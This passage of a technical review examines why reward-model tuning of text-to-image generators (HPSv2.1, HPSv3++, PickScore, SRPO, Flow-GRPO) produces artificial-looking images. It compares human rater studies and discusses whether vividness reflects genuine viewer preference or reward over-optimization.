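With ordinary AlignProp, HPSv2.1 rose while PickScore fell, a sign of over-optimization. Flattening reversed the fall, but it also raised HPSv2.1 by seven points. If flattening only stopped the generator from exploiting the reward, it should have lowered that score, or at least slowed its rise. The flattened gradient may simply train the generator better; without it, AlignProp had barely raised the reward. The supplement tests the image and weight changes separately, and for AlignProp each alone brought most of the gain. Comparing flattened and ordinary runs at equal HPSv2.1 would help distinguish better optimization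 from less exploitation.

PickScore and ImageReward may also miss the artifacts. Kim and Sim show tuned images with fewer malformed bodies and less garbled text, but don't count these faults. A simple check would be to blur the tuned images very slightly and measure how much of the HPSv2 gain disappears. If most of it disappeared, the gain must have depended on detail that people barely see.

Steep scores would help explain ReFL's fine noise. They are less likely to cause the stripes under Flow-GRPO, because it never uses the reward's gradient. Flattening the scores would not fix the sameness, for the same reason that dropout didn't.

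### Older scorers and newer images

A reward model learns from the images its annotators saw. *HPSv3++*, which presents a successor to HPSv3, argues that older reward models misjudge images from newer generators and from generators already changed by tuning. Its developers used Qwen-Image, a recent generator whose images were not in HPSv3's training data, to make six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of each six, once for appearance and once for how well the image matched the prompt.

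The instructions for judging appearance listed over-smoothed skin, repeated background patterns and broken bodies as failures, and an image with an obvious structural collapse could not be the best. This part of the dataset is therefore much closer to an artifact test than the older collections. All six images also come from one generator, as in group-relative training, so a scorer can't succeed just by recognizing the better generator.

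On these test pairs, ImageReward agreed with annotators 58.5% of the time on appearance and 63.6% on prompt match. HPSv3 reached about 75% and 73%, and HPSv3++ reached 79.1% and 88.1%. HPSv3++ had the advantage of having trained on pairs from the same collection.

HPSv3 had scored 76.9% on its own test set, so its drop on the newer images looks small. Two features of the newer dataset probably hide part of the drop. It pairs the best and worst of six images, which should be easier to tell apart than an ordinary pair. Its developers also removed a label whenever both HPSv3 and another model disagreed with the annotator, which would delete some of HPSv3's mistakes.

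The paper's other argument is based on how widely scores vary among images for one prompt. During tuning, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while that of HPSv3++ rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The developers interpret HPSv3's drop as a loss of ability to tell good images from bad, but tuning makes images more alike, so a sound scorer should give them more similar scores.

The rise in standard deviation also comes partly from the design of HPSv3++, which was trained to spread its scores out and takes the tuning stage as an input. When the developers changed only that input for a fixed set of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, the standard deviation rose from 0.72 to 1.05. A wider spread doesn't necessarily help the generator. The group-relative advantage divides by the standard deviation, so doubling every score leaves the update unchanged.

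Tuning runs with Flow-GRPO give more useful evidence. On FLUX.1-dev, training with HPSv3 raised GenEval from 0.870 to 0.893 by step 200, but it fell to 0.825 by step 500. With HPSv3++, it was still 0.903 at step 500. CLIPScore fell from 0.271 to 0.263 with HPSv3 and to 0.246 with HPSv3++. If Ba and colleagues are right about CLIP, richer images could explain some of the drop with HPSv3++. On Qwen-Image, GenEval with HPSv3++ peaked at 0.976 at step 300 and ended at 0.968, just below HPSv3's 0.970. The developers report that both reward models became more prone to reward hacking under aggressive training settings.

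## How people judge the tuned images

Most of the judgments so far came from researchers looking at their own images or from vision-language models used in place of human viewers. Two studies used human raters instead, and their results seem to conflict. In one, trained annotators found images tuned on HPSv2.1 no more realistic than the base model's, and often less so. In the other, raters preferred images with the changes that PickScore tuning makes, including the less saturated colour.

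### Realism after tuning on HPSv2.1

In the first study, from the SRPO paper, Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev in five ways, always with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Three were existing methods: ReFL, DanceGRPO and DRaFT-LV, a lower-variance version of DRaFT. The other two were SRPO and Direct-Align, which is SRPO without its main component. The evaluators were ten trained annotators and three experts. Five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts as Excellent, Good, Pass or Fail. The last three columns give the percentage of Excellent ratings.

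| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

The three existing methods all raised HPSv2.1 scores. DRaFT-LV left realism unchanged, while ReFL and DanceGRPO reduced the share of Excellent ratings by about a third.

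That drop, from 8.2% to 5.5%, is less certain than it looks because five people rated each picture, and people looking at the same picture tend to agree. If each model's roughly 2,500 ratings were independent, the drop would be nearly four standard errors. If the five raters always agreed, only the 500 pictures would count, and the drop would be 1.7 standard errors, which chance could produce. The actual figure is between these two.

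Under the realism instructions, annotators looked for oily surfaces, oversaturated colour, abnormal highlights on edges, overly simple texture, deformed shapes and wrong lettering, and lowered the rating by one level for each problem. The score is therefore close to a count of visible artifacts and more useful here than a general question about quality. However, annotators judged each problem in comparison with the other images. A FLUX image could lose a level because the SRPO image beside it had richer texture, so the low rates for the other five models may partly reflect the images they were compared with.

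An image counted as Excellent overall only if it was Excellent on every dimension, including detail and prompt match, so the overall rating did not show which image people liked best.

Shen and colleagues were also evaluating their own method, with a rubric that lists the faults SRPO is meant to remove. This is a good reason to discount the size of SRPO's lead. It is a weaker reason to doubt the older methods' poor results, because Direct-Align is also their own work and did about as badly.

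### Using the reward against the artificial look

SRPO is an interesting test of HPSv2.1 because it keeps the reward model and changes only how training uses it. HPSv2.1 compares an image's embedding with the prompt's. SRPO makes this comparison twice, once with a phrase such as "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and once with "CG Render", and takes the difference:

reward = f(x) · (C_1 − C_2)

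Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, and C_1 and C_2 are the embeddings of the two extended prompts. A glossy highlight that raises both scores by 0.02 adds nothing to the reward, while natural skin texture that raises the first score by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.01 adds 0.03. A feature therefore increases the reward only if HPSv2.1 associates it more with photographs than with computer graphics.

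Plain subtraction has a cost, because both extended prompts contain the original one and most of it cancels. A dog could then earn nearly as much as a cat for the prompt "cat". Shen and colleagues therefore allow unequal weights, for example

reward = f(x) · (k · C_1 + (1 − k) · C_2)

With k = 1.5, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. Because they add up to 1, the original prompt keeps its full influence, but so does any bias that the two scores share. The contrast can outweigh that bias but can't remove it. SRPO largely preserved prompt match, since its GenEval score fell by 0.013, compared with 0.093 for DanceGRPO.

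The Direct-Align part lets training reach the early sampling steps. Predicting a finished image from a very noisy blend in one step usually gives a poor picture, which is why ReFL works only on late steps. Direct-Align starts from a finished image and adds noise that it has stored. Since it knows the noise ε, it can reverse the blend exactly:

x_0 = (x_t − σ_t · ε) / α_t

The network removes only a small part of the noise, and Direct-Align uses the stored copy to remove the rest. The recovered picture is clean enough to score, even from an early step. Direct-Align also gives less weight to the late steps, which are the most prone to artifacts.

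Direct-Align reached 5.9% for realism with the ordinary HPSv2.1 score and 38.9% with the contrast between the two prompts (SRPO). The SRPO run was shorter (5.3 GPU-hours against 16), but less training can't explain the difference, because the untuned base model reached only 8.2%. Annotators judged SRPO's images very differently from the base model's, even though the two sets had the same average HPSv2.1 score. HPSv2.1 evidently encodes something about realism that its ordinary score hardly reflects.

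The gap between the "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" scores is less dependable as a detector. Shen and colleagues report it for every model. It fell from 0.463 to 0.414 under DanceGRPO, in line with the human ratings, but rose slightly to 0.470 under ReFL, although annotators found ReFL's images less realistic.

Two other groups found SRPO's images unusually realistic. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used several vision-language models to compare generated images with real photographs. The models picked SRPO's image over the photograph as more realistic 40.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for FLUX.1-dev. SRPO also ranked first in *Too Vivid to Be Real?* on a measure of natural colour. The measure is a network whose scores correlated at 0.85 with trained annotators' ratings of 6,690 images.

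SRPO's lead in aesthetics has less outside support. Ye and colleagues write that SRPO still lacks aesthetic quality, though they were promoting a rival method. In their tests, it scored lower than FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 (29.7 against 31.2, with scores multiplied by 100).

### Raters who preferred the changed images

Meral and colleagues ran the second study on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They tested the two sets of steering vectors described earlier, one copied from the PickScore-tuned model and one trained on PickScore directly. They also tested a matching pair of sets for a model tuned to spell requested words correctly.

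Twenty-five raters compared pairs of images for 50 prompts, giving about 500 judgments per comparison. They preferred the steered image to the base model's 60% to 65% of the time overall, counting a tie as half a win. They preferred it 60% to 67% of the time for aesthetics and 62% to 68% for prompt following. The steered images won 50% to 52% overall against the fully tuned models, not a detectable difference.

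Nobody compared the tuned models with the base model directly, but it is reasonable to infer that raters would have preferred the tuned models. A result near 50% from 500 judgments leaves room for a true difference of at least four points either way, but that margin is smaller than the steered images' lead over the base model.

Raters chose images made with the vectors copied from the PickScore-tuned model 64% of the time, even though the vectors also reproduced that model's colour loss. The drained colour evidently didn't spoil the images for most people, but it may not be why they chose them, since the same images also followed the prompt better. Raters couldn't judge the loss of variety, because each comparison showed only one picture from each model.

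The spelling reward doesn't measure beauty, yet raters preferred the aesthetics of images steered with it 60% to 67% of the time, about as often as with PickScore. Perhaps garbled lettering makes a whole picture look worse. So a preference for steered images in such a study doesn't show that viewers like the particular finish that a preference model rewards.

### Why both results can hold

Different rewards have different side effects. HPSv2.1 tends to add gloss and vivid colour, which the realism rubric explicitly penalized, while PickScore made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's colours more muted. The base model may matter too. Ye and colleagues list smooth skin and oily faces among the common faults of current generators, including FLUX.1 Pro. If FLUX.1-dev shares these faults, tuning it with HPSv2.1 makes them worse.

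The amount of tuning is harder to compare. The user study included the PickScore model tuned with a KL penalty but not the one tuned without it, which lost more colour. In Shen and colleagues' table, DanceGRPO raised HPSv2.1 by only 0.008, about an eighth of the gain that its developers reported on FLUX. The smaller gain seems more likely to come from a difference in how the two groups computed HPSv2.1 than from lighter tuning, because GenEval fell by nearly as much as in the developers' own run.

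The two studies' results may differ partly because one asked about realism and the other about preference. A polished illustration can be pleasant and still look nothing like a photograph. But this can't fully explain the difference, because both studies also asked about aesthetics. Excellent ratings for aesthetics became less common under ReFL and DanceGRPO, while Meral and colleagues' raters found the steered images more attractive.

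Part of the remaining conflict may come from how the studies score images. In an invented example, annotators rate a base model's images 8% Excellent, 22% Good, 30% Pass and 40% Fail, and a tuned model's images 5%, 35%, 45% and 15%. The share of Excellent images falls by more than a third. Yet in random pairings of one image from each model, with ties counted as half, the tuned image wins 61% of the time because far fewer of the tuned model's images are rated Fail. A model can therefore produce fewer Excellent images and still come out ahead in pairwise comparisons. Shen and colleagues themselves write that DanceGRPO can improve aesthetic quality, which is hard to reconcile with its Excellent rate unless the lower levels improved.

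Asking the same raters both questions about the same pairs would settle much of this. Meral and colleagues had a suitable model, a public version of FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 with DanceGRPO, but ran their user study only on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

### A person in place of the reward model

If a tuned generator has an artificial look because its reward model is flawed, the look should disappear when a person supplies the reward. McAllister and colleagues built a prototype of such a system with their paired-sample method, using no reward model or existing preference data. One of them chose the better image in each of 3,200 pairs over about four hours, and they trained the generator on these choices in 50 rounds. Each round used new images from the latest version of the generator.

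They present the results as sample pictures, including a baby bird on a piece of metal and a cat floating in the International Space Station, and describe the change over the 50 rounds as progress. They discuss the run's efficiency, but not whether the colours became stronger or weaker, or whether the pictures became glossier or more alike. The run therefore shows that training on live choices is practical, but not what look those choices produce.

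It was also very short. The 3,200 pairs contain 6,400 images, about 4% of the number the same method had generated when its main run reached its best point, just before oversaturation set in. Even a clean result would therefore be weak evidence about what happens later. And because one person made all the choices, human taste in general can't be distinguished from that person's own.

A longer run with several people would be a much better test. If chroma energy and luminance energy changed in the same way under people's live choices as under a reward model, the reward model's errors could not be the only cause of those changes.

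### Taste or error?

In *Naturalness and Image Quality*, de Ridder (1995) varied the colourfulness of photographs and asked viewers to judge quality and naturalness separately. Viewers preferred more colourful versions even though they found them somewhat unnatural. The effect was strongest at the photographs' original lightness and weakened as they became darker. No generator or reward model was involved, so some of the vividness under HPSv2 probably reflects a real preference. HPSv2's training data also leans toward colourful images, which supports this interpretation.

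*Too Vivid to Be Real?* states that human ratings favour exaggerated saturation and contrast, but its experiment tested scoring networks rather than people. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 gave real photographs higher scores after the researchers raised the saturation to unnatural levels. These networks learned from human choices, so the result is some evidence that people share this preference. However, generators tuned on PickScore often produce less colourful images, so a scorer's response to edited photographs doesn't reliably predict the effect of tuning on it.

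A face's attractiveness can also affect how people judge image fidelity. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. Two faces in each set were real photographs, but the instructions described all four as AI-generated. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when asked to judge image fidelity. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. In a simulated leaderboard built from these rankings, attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 rating points, which is equivalent to winning roughly two out of three comparisons.

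It is plausible but largely untested that people pick the glossy image because they look too briefly. McAllister and colleagues' run left at most 4.5 seconds per pair, including time for image generation and training. *Attractive Faces* found less bias among participants who took longer over the survey, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. *PrefGen* (2025) describes crowd workers as more likely than experts to judge on first impressions and surface cues such as colour palette. It didn't measure this, although its crowd study did produce larger margins than its expert study.

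Other faults are hard to explain as viewers' taste. No evidence shows that viewers prefer Flow-GRPO's stripes or PickScore's muted colour. The SRPO study also suggests that annotators didn't prefer gloss, since aesthetics ratings rose fourfold when the images moved away from the glossy finish. The ratings should have fallen if annotators had liked it.

A reward can also cause errors by applying a real human preference to every prompt. *Attractive Faces* used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With PixArt-α, 20 updates raised the predicted attractiveness of the faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, contrary to the prompt. HPSv2.1 had presumably learned that people like attractive faces.

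People often disagree about which image is better, but a generator tuned hard enough produces the majority's choice every time, so its images share a uniform style even when the preference for that style is mild. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 59.7% between annotators for HPSv2's dataset. If opinion were split equally strongly on every pair, that rate would mean that about 72% of people preferred one image and 28% the other.

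Pairwise choices also record only which image is better, not how much of a quality is enough. For example, viewers might prefer saturation 20% above natural, while the training images range from 20% below natural to 10% above it. The more saturated image would then win whenever nothing else differed, and a reward model could easily learn that more is always better. Tuning would push the images past the level viewers like, and the reward model would have no examples of images that were too saturated. Vivid colour under HPSv2 is probably best explained this way, as a change in the direction viewers like that goes too far.
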